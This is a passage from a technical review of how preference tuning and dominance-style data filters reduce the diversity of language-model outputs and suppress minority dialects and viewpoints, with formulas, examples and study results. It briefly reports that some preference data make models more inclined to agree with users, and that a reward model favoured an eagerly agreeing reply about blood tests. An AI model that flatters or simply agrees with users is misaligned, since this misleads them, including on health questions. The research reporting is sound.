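Karouzos and colleagues give lower shares in their text: 83.4% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. These don't follow from their published averages, so they may have combined prompts or models in another way. IFEval's share is well above MBPP's in both sets of figures, but it is much less certain whether real narrowing accounts for a minority or a majority of the loss on MBPP.

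The method may also underestimate narrowing on hard tasks. It can compare correct answers only on problems that a model solved at least twice. In this analysis, the base model's accuracy was 18% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, so the base model's correct answers probably come mainly from easy problems, which tend to have fewer different solutions.

A dominance filter can keep mistakes and discard good answers. If correctness is the only criterion, all the right answers tie, so the filter keeps them all and discards the wrong ones. But if developers add brevity as a second criterion, the shortest right answer dominates the longer ones. If the shortest answer of all is wrong, it survives too, because nothing beats it on brevity. The filter could then keep one right answer and one wrong one, even if the pool contained a dozen different correct solutions.

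The same problem occurs with open-ended answers, as the eight responses from the earlier example show. The filter discards E, which is only slightly less helpful than C, but keeps A, which is much less harmless than either. Discarding E doesn't control quality in the way that discarding a wrong answer does.

### The case that little of value was lost

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that alignment mostly removes poor answers and merges the good ones. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on two sets of questions with several reasonable answers. One set contained 434 contested questions, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark. The average word overlap between answers to the same question in this set rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after alignment. GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5, and the answers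 became about 11 times longer.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. On the other set, 50 open-ended questions, they compared each chat model answer with five base model answers, and GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer the chat answer covered. Base answers with low coverage tended to be unhelpful. On the contested questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers several views.

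A front filter could cause the same shift. If reward models score a balanced answer above the one-sided answers on every criterion, the balanced answer dominates the others. The filtered data would then contain fewer kinds of answer but more views within each answer. However, Lake and colleagues' test covers only the information in answers, so it would not detect the loss of a dialect.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, go further and report that preference tuning can increase useful diversity. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which specified the input but left the program's purpose open. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. In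 its simplest form, the measure is

effective diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs written.

Suppose an SFT model and a preference-tuned model each generate 32 programs. The SFT model produces 10 valid programs, all distinct, while the preference-tuned model produces 30 valid programs, of which only 15 are distinct. The preference-tuned model repeats itself far more, yet its effective diversity is higher, at 15/32 (0.47) compared with 10/32 (0.31).

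Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models, mainly because more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates. On the programming tasks, the gain over SFT was clear for models trained with RL but not statistically significant for those trained with DPO. In creative writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, both the RL and DPO models scored higher than the SFT models.

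For code, Shypula and colleagues mostly used a pairwise version of the measure, which treats a valid program and an invalid one as different. Some of the measured diversity could therefore come from failures. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and failed otherwise would score about 0.5 out of 1, while a model that wrote that program every time would score 0.

These results are compatible with those for Olmo 3, where right answers also became more alike while their number rose. Someone who samples many programs and keeps those that work could have more to choose from after preference tuning. Whether tuning helps a person who wants several different good stories depends on how good a story must be to count, and a high threshold favours the tuned model.

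### Blaming a single method

Earlier research tended to trace the loss of diversity to one method. Karouzos and colleagues cite studies that attributed sameness in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward-based stage, and in reasoning to SFT. The Olmo 3 results could reconcile these findings, since the largest loss came at SFT in one lineage, while DPO removed a further large share in the other. A study of a single lineage could easily attribute an effect to the method when it depends on the data or on what earlier stages had already removed.

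Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, examined an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, with a measure that needs no embeddings. A separate base model reads a set of answers to one prompt, one after another. If the answers resemble each other, the last one is easy to predict from those before it. The score is

diversity = C × aₙ,

where aₙ is how surprising the last of n answers is, in bits per byte, and C measures how plausible the answers are individually. Without C, random characters would score highest, because nothing makes them predictable. For OLMo 2, the score fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RL. Think's small recovery during RL is therefore not a general rule, even within one family of models.

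### Sameness between models

Different models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

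It is hard to tell how much of this similarity is excessive. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but even two people answering the same request would score higher because they would write about the same subject. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers from 43 of the original models that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the share, so some excess similarity remains after the stricter comparison.

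Neither study has a sample of human answers. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so its popularity in the models' answers could reflect human writing as well as a fault in training. The Olmo 3 study also lacks a human comparison, because it measures diversity against the base model. A base model gives many answers that no person would, so a model can lose diversity relative to it without becoming less varied than people.

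Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, although the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem only by changing how the model is used, but the only such change they tested was turning off the reasoning. Better prompts seem able to recover at least some of the lost variety.

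Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble each other because they share data or train on other models' outputs, but they don't establish the cause. Olmo 3 Think fits the second explanation, since its SFT answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Dominance filters could add a third cause if many developers used the same public reward models as criteria, because the filters would tend to favour the same kinds of answer even if the developers started with different data.

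Reward models may also be least reliable when dominance filters use them to separate answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from six leading reward models. The correlation was lower among answers that people rated similarly. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because similar ratings leave less variation to predict. But a dominance filter would discard E in favour of C even if people considered them equally good.

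### How close the Olmo 3 data come to a dominance filter

*Olmo 3* describes heavy data filtering that removed unfinished reasoning, code that failed tests, answers that broke explicit instructions, and overly repetitive text. It also removed or reduced some topics, such as requests for images. Unlike a dominance filter, these filters mostly check each example separately, so one good answer can't eliminate another.

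The comparison between Think and Instruct is mainly about the breadth of the sources, but it doesn't isolate breadth, because the two lineages also differ in their prompts, their preference pairs, and whether the examples include reasoning. Instruct also starts from a checkpoint that had already lost most of its diversity, so its results combine the effect of broader data with the effect of retraining a narrow model. A controlled test would start two runs from the base model with the same prompts and number of examples, and change only how many teachers wrote the answers.

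Karouzos and colleagues also didn't measure how varied the training answers were, so it is unclear whether Think accurately copied narrow data, as Skobelev and colleagues' bound predicts for a close fit, or whether training made its answers less varied than the data.

The Think data give some evidence about one remedy for filtered datasets, keeping several answers per prompt. About a third of the SFT examples came from a set of maths problems with 16 answers each, yet Think retained only 30% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K and 43% on algebra problems. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, but the correct answers also became more alike. All 16 answers came from one teacher, so they may not have differed much.

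The preference pairs are closer to what a dominance filter would keep, because the developers built many of them from two models with a clear gap in ability. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the original version of this recipe, in which Qwen3-32B writes the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, writes the rejected one. The larger model would usually win on most criteria, so many of these pairs would probably pass a pair filter. DPO on such pairs reduced diversity a little in Think and a lot in Instruct, but no run used conflicting pairs for comparison. The same paper reports that training on pairs of this kind can make a model more inclined to agree with its users, even when the data are neutral. Pairs in which one response wins on every criterion can therefore still teach a model a trait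 that none of the criteria measures.

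## What happens to minority preferences and styles

If even a small majority of raters prefers one kind of response, preference tuning can make a model give that kind almost every time. A pair filter can make this worse or prevent it, depending mainly on whether the criteria conflict over a style consistently or in ways that vary from pair to pair. Neither kind of dominance filter protects a style that scores slightly lower than another on every criterion.

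### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. A reward model that fits their choices exactly must satisfy σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so the gap between the two rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Since RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), the tuned model's odds are

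P(A)/P(B) = [P₀(A)/P₀(B)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β),

where P₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for both RLHF and DPO. They note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

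The minority's choice can lose most of its share even when the starting model strongly favours it. If B makes up 90% of the starting model's responses but only 40% of raters prefer it, its share falls to 14% after tuning. Minority choices can also lose out when there are more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. Under their formula for several options, a model that starts with equal probabilities for each policy and is tuned at β = 0.1 would choose the most popular one more than 99.99% of the time.

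These figures describe the best possible solution to the training problem, which real training usually stops well short of. Amplifying the majority can also be useful, because it corrects raters' mistakes as a majority vote would. Raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues report that much of this is thought to be random error. But the formula applies equally to mistakes and minority tastes.

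Real models can lose much of their diversity on questions where people disagree. In the Olmo 3 study, diversity in the Think lineage fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, and by 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

Reinforcement learning can also favour common responses when raters have no preference between them and the rarer ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that, without a penalty, the ratio of two responses' probabilities changes during training at the rate

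d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is a response's reward minus the current average. Suppose formal, dialect and nonsense responses make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a model's outputs, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.8, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, and formal responses gain on equally good dialect ones. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable even among equal rewards, but their equation requires a worse alternative. If every response has the same reward, a is zero and nothing changes. A penalty toward the starting model also changes the outcome, because the best solution then keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions.

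### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

Slocum and colleagues trace the amplification to the penalty in RLHF, which does two jobs at once. It is a KL divergence, which splits into two parts:

KL(P‖P₀) = H(P, P₀) − H(P).

The cross-entropy H(P, P₀) is high when the tuned model gives responses that the starting model would rarely give. The entropy H(P) is high when the tuned model's responses are varied. Ordinary tuning gives both parts the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), their alternative, keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight, α. For two responses, the best solution becomes

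P(A) ∝ P₀(A)^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 turns a 60:40 preference among raters into an 88:12 split in the model's responses, instead of 98:2. At α = 1, the split matches the raters' preferences. But a higher α weakens the influence of the starting model. At α = 1, if two responses have equal reward, one that started out 1,000 times less likely than the other ends up half as likely. This may partly explain why quality fell at high α. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate values.

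They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. The usual way to get more varied responses is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. At temperatures much above 1, the DPO model's text soon became nonsense. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising DPO's temperature on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. Its advantage was smaller against sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens, but it still beat all of them on six of the nine combinations.

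Slocum and colleagues also asked the models to respond to 60 political statements, 32 times each. SPL's responses covered a wider range of agreement and disagreement than DPO's and stayed more coherent than DPO's responses at a high temperature. The researchers did not compare this range with the views of any real population, so the result doesn't show that the model represented minorities in proportion.

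The clearest practical benefit was on hard maths problems. The table shows how often at least one attempt at a GSM8K problem was correct, with SPL's α set 10% higher than its β.

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | SPL, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | SPL, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

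SPL did worse than DPO on a single attempt at every difficulty level, and its variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. Even with many attempts, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems when both methods used a sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens, while SPL did better on the hard problems from MATH, a more difficult set.

### When every rater agrees

If all raters prefer A, then p = 1 and the odds of A are infinite for any β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then never produces B, however strong the penalty.

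Small samples of raters often look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A and three raters judge the pair, all three choose A about half the time. With only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF handles apparent unanimity better than DPO, because in practice the reward model never puts an infinite gap between the rewards of two responses. Stopping DPO early also reduces the problem.

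"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which uses the share of raters who prefer a response instead of the logarithm of their odds. Since a share can't exceed 1, the penalty for moving away from the original model always has some effect. If the original model is equally likely to give either of two responses, the tuned model's log-odds of giving the first are (p − 1/2)/β, where p is the share of raters who prefer it and β is the strength of the penalty. The table compares the three methods at β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities.

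| Raters who prefer A | A's share with RLHF or DPO | With SPL (α = 0.2) | With IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 60% | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO amplifies small majorities much less, but at this β it still nearly eliminates a response that everyone rejects. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it only on artificial problems with a few possible responses, so their experiments don't show how well it preserves variety in a language model.

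### When a pair filter protects a minority

A pair filter keeps only the pairs on which all criteria agree, so the remaining data is unanimous across criteria rather than raters. The eight responses from the earlier example can form eight pairs of one formal and one dialect response. Both criteria favour the formal response in two of these pairs, C over F and D over H, and the criteria conflict in the other six. If a randomly chosen criterion labels each pair, formal responses win 62.5% of the time on average. If the model learns only which style wins, and the styles start out equally common, the best solution at β = 0.1 is 99.4% formal. After filtering, formal responses win every remaining comparison, so the best solution contains no dialect.

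At the start of training, however, the conflicting pairs cancel out, so the filter doesn't change the overall push toward formal responses. The filter matters later, when those pairs would have begun to counteract this push. One short pass over the data might therefore produce similar models with or without the filter. But if developers replace the discarded pairs with new consistent ones, as in Reward Consistency Sampling, the push is stronger from the beginning.

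A filter can also protect a style by removing every comparison that would count against it. Suppose three of five criteria always favour formal responses and the other two always favour dialect. Without a filter, random labels favour formal responses 60% of the time, and the tuned model gives formal responses 98% of the time. A pair filter discards every comparison between the two styles, so the data doesn't directly favour either one. The table compares this with two other cases, again at β = 0.1 and from equal shares.

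| The five criteria | Pairs kept | Formal wins among kept pairs | Formal share without filter | Formal share with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three always favour formal, two always favour dialect | 0% | – | 98% | 50% if nothing else moves it |
| Each favours formal in a random 60% of pairs | 8.8% | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |
| All five always favour formal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first two cases, 60% of the individual judgements favour formal responses, yet the filter has opposite effects. It protects dialect when each criterion has a consistent preference and these preferences conflict. If the criteria instead vary independently from pair to pair, the filter keeps the pairs on which they agree, and most of those favour the formal response. With K such criteria, the odds that a kept pair favours the formal response are (p/(1 − p))ᴷ, where p is the probability that one criterion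 favours it. The filter then has the same effect on the best solution as dividing β by K.

Filtering also shortens training. In the table's second case, one pass over the kept pairs initially pushes the model toward formal responses only about a third as strongly as one pass over the unfiltered data. The filter could therefore leave more dialect than unfiltered training after a short run, but less after a long one.

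The protection in the first case is not guaranteed either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the data compare only the first two, so many shares for the third fit the data equally well. A dialect that appears in no kept comparison may stay at its starting share, but it can also become more or less common as the model learns from other pairs. For example, if formal responses often beat plain ones, the model might learn to write formally in general.

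### Evidence that scores disfavour minority styles

Human raters may favour ordinary text even when an unusual response is just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + w · log P₀(y) + noise,

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and P₀(y) is its probability under a base model. To estimate the weight w, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer in which raters had judged both responses equally correct. They then tested whether the response that was more probable per token had received a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, so some of this may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

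If the reward has this form, the best solution after RLHF is

P(y) ∝ P₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + w/β.

When two responses are equally useful, tuning therefore increases the advantage of the more typical one. The size of this effect is hard to establish from the HelpSteer estimate, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. Using the estimate in the formula unchanged, with w = 0.57 and β = 0.1, gives a γ of 6.7, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into more than 10,000 to 1. For responses of 100 tokens, however, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, which gives a γ of 1.06 and odds of 4.3 to 1. So the bias could be real but cause little narrowing by itself.

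More data would not remove it. Skobelev and colleagues point out that effects like this persist as preference datasets grow.

Tuning may make unusual responses rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that asks for several responses at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. These figures measure overall diversity, so a rare dialect could still be missing from the outputs.

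Reward models learn from such raters, and some show a bias against dialect. Mire and colleagues found mixed results on which texts reward models score higher, but they also tested whether the models could tell good dialect responses from bad ones. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse response, and translated everything into African American Language with the same rule-based software. All 17 reward models picked the better response less often after translation. The drop averaged four percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, where a user asked for help interpreting blood test results, a reward model scored the cautious response higher in mainstream English but the eagerly agreeing one higher in dialect.

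Less accurate scores also make criteria disagree more often. If two criteria are each right 78% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 66% of pairs. At 74%, they agree on 62%. A pair filter would therefore discard slightly more dialect pairs even if the scores favoured neither style overall.

Another of their tests is more relevant to conversations in which the user writes in dialect. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream response above its dialect version, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. This preference was only slightly stronger when the prompt was in mainstream English, so matching the user's dialect did little to raise a response's score. The dialect responses were again machine translations, so awkward wording could explain part of the gap.

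Speakers of a dialect don't necessarily want a chatbot to use it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A filter that removes dialect responses could therefore match some speakers' preferences while leaving others without a chatbot that uses their dialect.

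Similar concerns arose earlier about the filters that choose text for a model's original training. These often score web pages by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia, books and newspapers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) recreated OpenAI's GPT-3 filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. The filter favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Using the first or second person lowered an article's score by about five points. Larger schools may simply produce better-edited newspapers, but the choice of pronoun is a matter of style. The filter used a single score, so the study is evidence about proxies for quality, not about dominance.

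### A small disadvantage on every criterion

A dominance filter ignores how much higher one response scores than another. Suppose every formal response in a dataset has a dialect version with the same content, and reward models score the dialect version 0.01 points lower on each criterion. Every dialect response is then dominated, so a filter that keeps only non-dominated responses removes the style entirely. A scalar filter that kept the best half of the responses would keep roughly half of each style, because such a small difference would rarely change which responses it kept.

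Typicality bias could produce this pattern by breaking ties. When C and its dialect twin C′ had identical scores, neither dominated the other. If the same slight preference for typical text raises both C's helpfulness and harmlessness scores above those of C′, C dominates C′.

Real scores would seldom be so uniform. Suppose the formal twin scores higher on each of two criteria in 75% of pairs, and the criteria are independent. The formal twin then scores higher on both in 56% of pairs and the dialect twin in 6%, while in the rest each scores higher on one. A front filter that compared only twins would keep 44% of the dialect responses and 94% of the formal ones. A pair filter would keep about nine pairs that preferred the formal response for every one that preferred the dialect response, whereas the ratio on either criterion alone is three to one.

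Developers could reduce this effect by treating very close scores as ties. With a tolerance of half a point, for example, a 0.01-point lead would no longer make C dominate C′. Protecting a style against a larger bias would instead require less biased criteria or separate filtering for each style.

### Methods that protect minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 to protect groups of people rather than styles. They argue that a single reward model can't represent raters with different preferences. Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and tunes the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off.

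Suppose 80% of raters give response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, while the other 20% do the opposite. Ignoring any penalty, a model that maximises the average score would always give A, and the minority's average would be 0. MaxMin-RLHF would give each response half the time, so both groups would average 0.5. But if both groups scored a third response, C, at 0.6, MaxMin-RLHF would always give C, which would be better for the minority but would leave no variety in the model's outputs. A front filter that used the two groups' scores as criteria would keep all three responses.

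*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, as a filter that preserves rare, high-quality responses. For each prompt, DivPO samples a pool of responses and divides it into good and bad ones by reward. It then uses the most unusual good response as the chosen one and the least unusual bad response as the rejected one.

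If the threshold is a total score of 12, responses B, C, D and E count as good and the other four as bad. DivPO chooses E, the only plain response among the good ones, and rejects A, the only formal response among the bad ones. A pair filter would discard this pair because A is more helpful and E is more harmless. Both dialect responses count as bad, so DivPO can't choose either of them. Lowering the threshold to 11 would let DivPO consider them alongside E. The method can protect a rare style only if some responses in that style score above the threshold, and a biased reward model could keep them all below it.

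Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) preserves different ways of completing a task. Ko, Lee and colleagues designed it for language models that act as agents, for example by shopping on a website (*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, 2026). DDO returns to a point partway through a successful attempt, has a stronger model try other actions from there, and records which of them also lead to success.

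DPO would usually compare successes with failures, which doesn't specify how to divide probability among the successes. DDO adds a target for that division. If two successful actions have probabilities q₁ and q₂ under the starting model, their target odds are (q₁/q₂)^α, with α normally set to 0.5. At that setting, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the rarer action's share of their combined probability rises from 10% to 25%. DDO still trains the model to avoid actions that lead to failure.

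Ko and colleagues tested DDO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two sets of game-like tasks and a simulated online shop. DDO had the highest success rates and the widest range of successful strategies of the training methods they compared, including versions of DivPO adapted to these tasks. Part of the improvement came from collecting data with branching attempts instead of ordinary ones, which raised DDO's success rate by 5 and 16 percentage points on the two sets of games.

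The tests didn't cover dialects or viewpoints, and their tasks had a clear definition of success. A similar rule could still work with a front filter. Training could make dominated responses less likely while setting target odds among those on the front, so that two responses with different strengths would both remain common. A response in a dialect would benefit only if it reached the front.

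## Whether training on narrower data makes models brittle

A filter can make a model brittle by removing whole kinds of task from the training data, even if it treats every style equally. Selecting examples by a quality score usually improves average performance. Keeping a wide range of tasks as well tends to help most on unfamiliar or difficult prompts. Variety in the model's outputs seems to matter less. In one study, models that gave nearly the same answer to a prompt every time did better on unfamiliar prompts than models with more varied answers.

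### Four ways to filter one pool of maths problems

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, filtered one pool of synthetic maths problems for quality, for diversity and for both. A language model first wrote 300,000 variations on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, and a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, attempted each one 16 times. The researchers dropped the problems that Gemma solved in less than 10% or more than 90% of its attempts. This left about 150,000 problems, each paired with one of Gemma's solutions that reached the intended answer. They measured quality by difficulty, so a problem that Gemma solved in 4 of 16 attempts scored 0.75.

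To measure diversity, another model labelled each problem with up to three of 100 skills, such as algebra or factoring polynomials. The quality filter favoured hard problems, the diversity filter selected problems across different combinations of skills, and the joint filter selected hard problems within those combinations. A random selection was the control. Each filter produced training sets of 4,096 to 32,768 problems.

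On MATH, the joint filter gave the best results at nearly every size, beating random selection by up to three points. Gemma-2-9B reached 45.5% when trained on 32,768 synthetic problems chosen by the joint filter, compared with 38% without synthetic data. Filtering for quality alone did better than filtering for diversity alone. On AIME, a harder US school competition, the diversity filter did about as well as the joint filter. With 96 attempts per problem, the model trained on the diverse set solved 25% of the problems, while the one trained on the random set solved 19%. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so that gap could be only two problems. The diverse set's advantage became clear only at about 16 attempts per problem.

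An earlier survey with the same lead author, *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024), describes the same pattern in other work. Data quality mainly helps on tasks like those in the training data, while diversity mainly helps on different tasks. The two often conflict.

Aiming for diversity when writing problems, rather than when filtering them, did not help. A method modelled on MAP-Elites produced fewer usable problems than the simplest method, though they covered 3,000 combinations of skills instead of 2,000. The resulting model scored 44% on MATH, compared with 47% for the simplest method, and also did worse on AIME. Havrilla and colleagues also found that harder problems were more likely to have wrong intended answers, so a method that kept building on the hardest problems could multiply mistakes. A dominance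 filter that used difficulty as a criterion would have the same weakness, because nothing can dominate the hardest problem in the pool, even if that problem's answer is wrong.

### Raising the worst answers

The QDIT method, from *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023), makes the same trade-off for general instructions. It builds a training set A one example at a time. The set's coverage of the pool is

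d(A) = Σ max sim(a, v), summed over every example v in the pool, with the maximum taken over all a in A,

where sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two prompts. At each step, QDIT adds the example a with the highest value of

(1 − α) · [d(A with a added) − d(A)] + α · q(a),

where q(a) is the example's quality and α is the weight on quality.

Suppose a pool has three recipe examples, whose prompts have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and one tax example, whose prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to the others. The recipe examples have qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the tax example has 0.6. QDIT first picks the best recipe example. A second recipe example would then add only 0.1 to the coverage, while the tax example would add 0.9. At α = 0.7, the second recipe example scores 0.59 and the tax example 0.69, so QDIT picks the tax example, but at α = 0.9 it picks the second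 recipe example.

Bukharin and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on sets chosen from five pools and scored its answers with a reward model. The table gives each model's average score on the 10% of prompts where it did worst.

| Pool | Examples chosen | Random | Quality only | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 10,000 of 1.3 million | 2.62 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 10,000 of 1 million | 2.58 | 3.39 | 3.55 |
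| Mixed | 10,000 of 270,000 | 2.26 | 2.97 | 3.05 |
| Alpaca | 3,000 of 52,000 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.51 |
| Dolly | 1,000 of 15,000 | 1.47 | 2.08 | 2.23 |

By this measure, quality filtering made the models less brittle. It raised the worst scores by an average of 0.62 over random selection, and QDIT added another 0.14. However, the reward model that produced these scores was also used to select the training examples for every pool except Alpaca. Claude 2 compared the models' answers on the hardest tenth of prompts with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. In that comparison, quality filtering did worse than random selection on two of the five pools, and QDIT did better than quality filtering on four.

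One of those two pools was Alpaca. Its quality-only set was used to train AlpaGasus, a 2023 model whose developers kept only the examples that ChatGPT rated highest. Training on this set also produced worse results on standard benchmarks than training on a random set, averaging 49.6 compared with 52.2. The largest loss was on DROP, which tests reasoning about facts in a passage, where the score fell from 26.3 to 19.6. QDIT restored the DROP score, but its average of 51.4 was still below that of random selection. Quality filtering raised the DROP score on three of the other pools, so the skill that suffers depends on what the filter removes.

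QDIT may work by making more of the test prompts familiar to the model. Bukharin and colleagues found that QDIT's training sets usually contained closer matches to the test prompts than the quality-only sets did. In one test prompt, a user wanted help with a short video. QDIT's set included a similar request, and the model trained on that set made useful suggestions. The closest example in the quality-only set was unrelated, and the other model only repeated the user's requirements.

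Bukharin and colleagues tried dividing the pool into clusters and taking equal numbers of the best examples from each, which would be a simple safeguard for a dominance filter. Average performance was slightly lower than QDIT's, and worst-case performance was often much lower. Some clusters may contain only poor examples, and equal quotas force the filter to keep them. QDIT avoids this but gives little protection to rare kinds of prompt, because its coverage is a sum over the whole pool. Covering a group of 100 similar prompts therefore adds about 100 times as much as covering one isolated prompt.

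### A newer selection method

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to find recurring concepts in a pool of conversations. Each concept has a value of roughly t^γ, where t is the total weight that the examples chosen so far contribute to it and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.5, an example with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the value of a concept that the set doesn't yet contain, but only 0.24 if the concept already has a total weight of 4. The filter gives better examples larger weights and uses quotas to avoid choosing mostly short conversations.

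They chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. The scores below combine nine benchmarks.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| Random 50,000 | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| QDIT | 45.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |

The H-MSAE selection had a higher average quality than a random one (4.99 compared with 3.85) and a slightly wider spread of embeddings, so quality and diversity didn't conflict. In a separate test on the smallest model, ignoring quality when selecting data lowered the score from 46.8 to 45.4. Cui and colleagues did not measure worst-case performance, and a model's average can rise even when it gets worse at some tasks. The 8B model trained on the H-MSAE selection solved 133 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, eight fewer than the model trained on random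 examples. The two smaller models solved more problems when trained on the H-MSAE selection than on random examples.

### What carries over to dominance filters

All these studies measure quality with a single score, so none of them tests a dominance filter. With one criterion, the Pareto front contains only the best example and any that tie with it. With several criteria, the filter can remove a kind of task in the same way it can remove a style, if the examples score slightly lower on every criterion.

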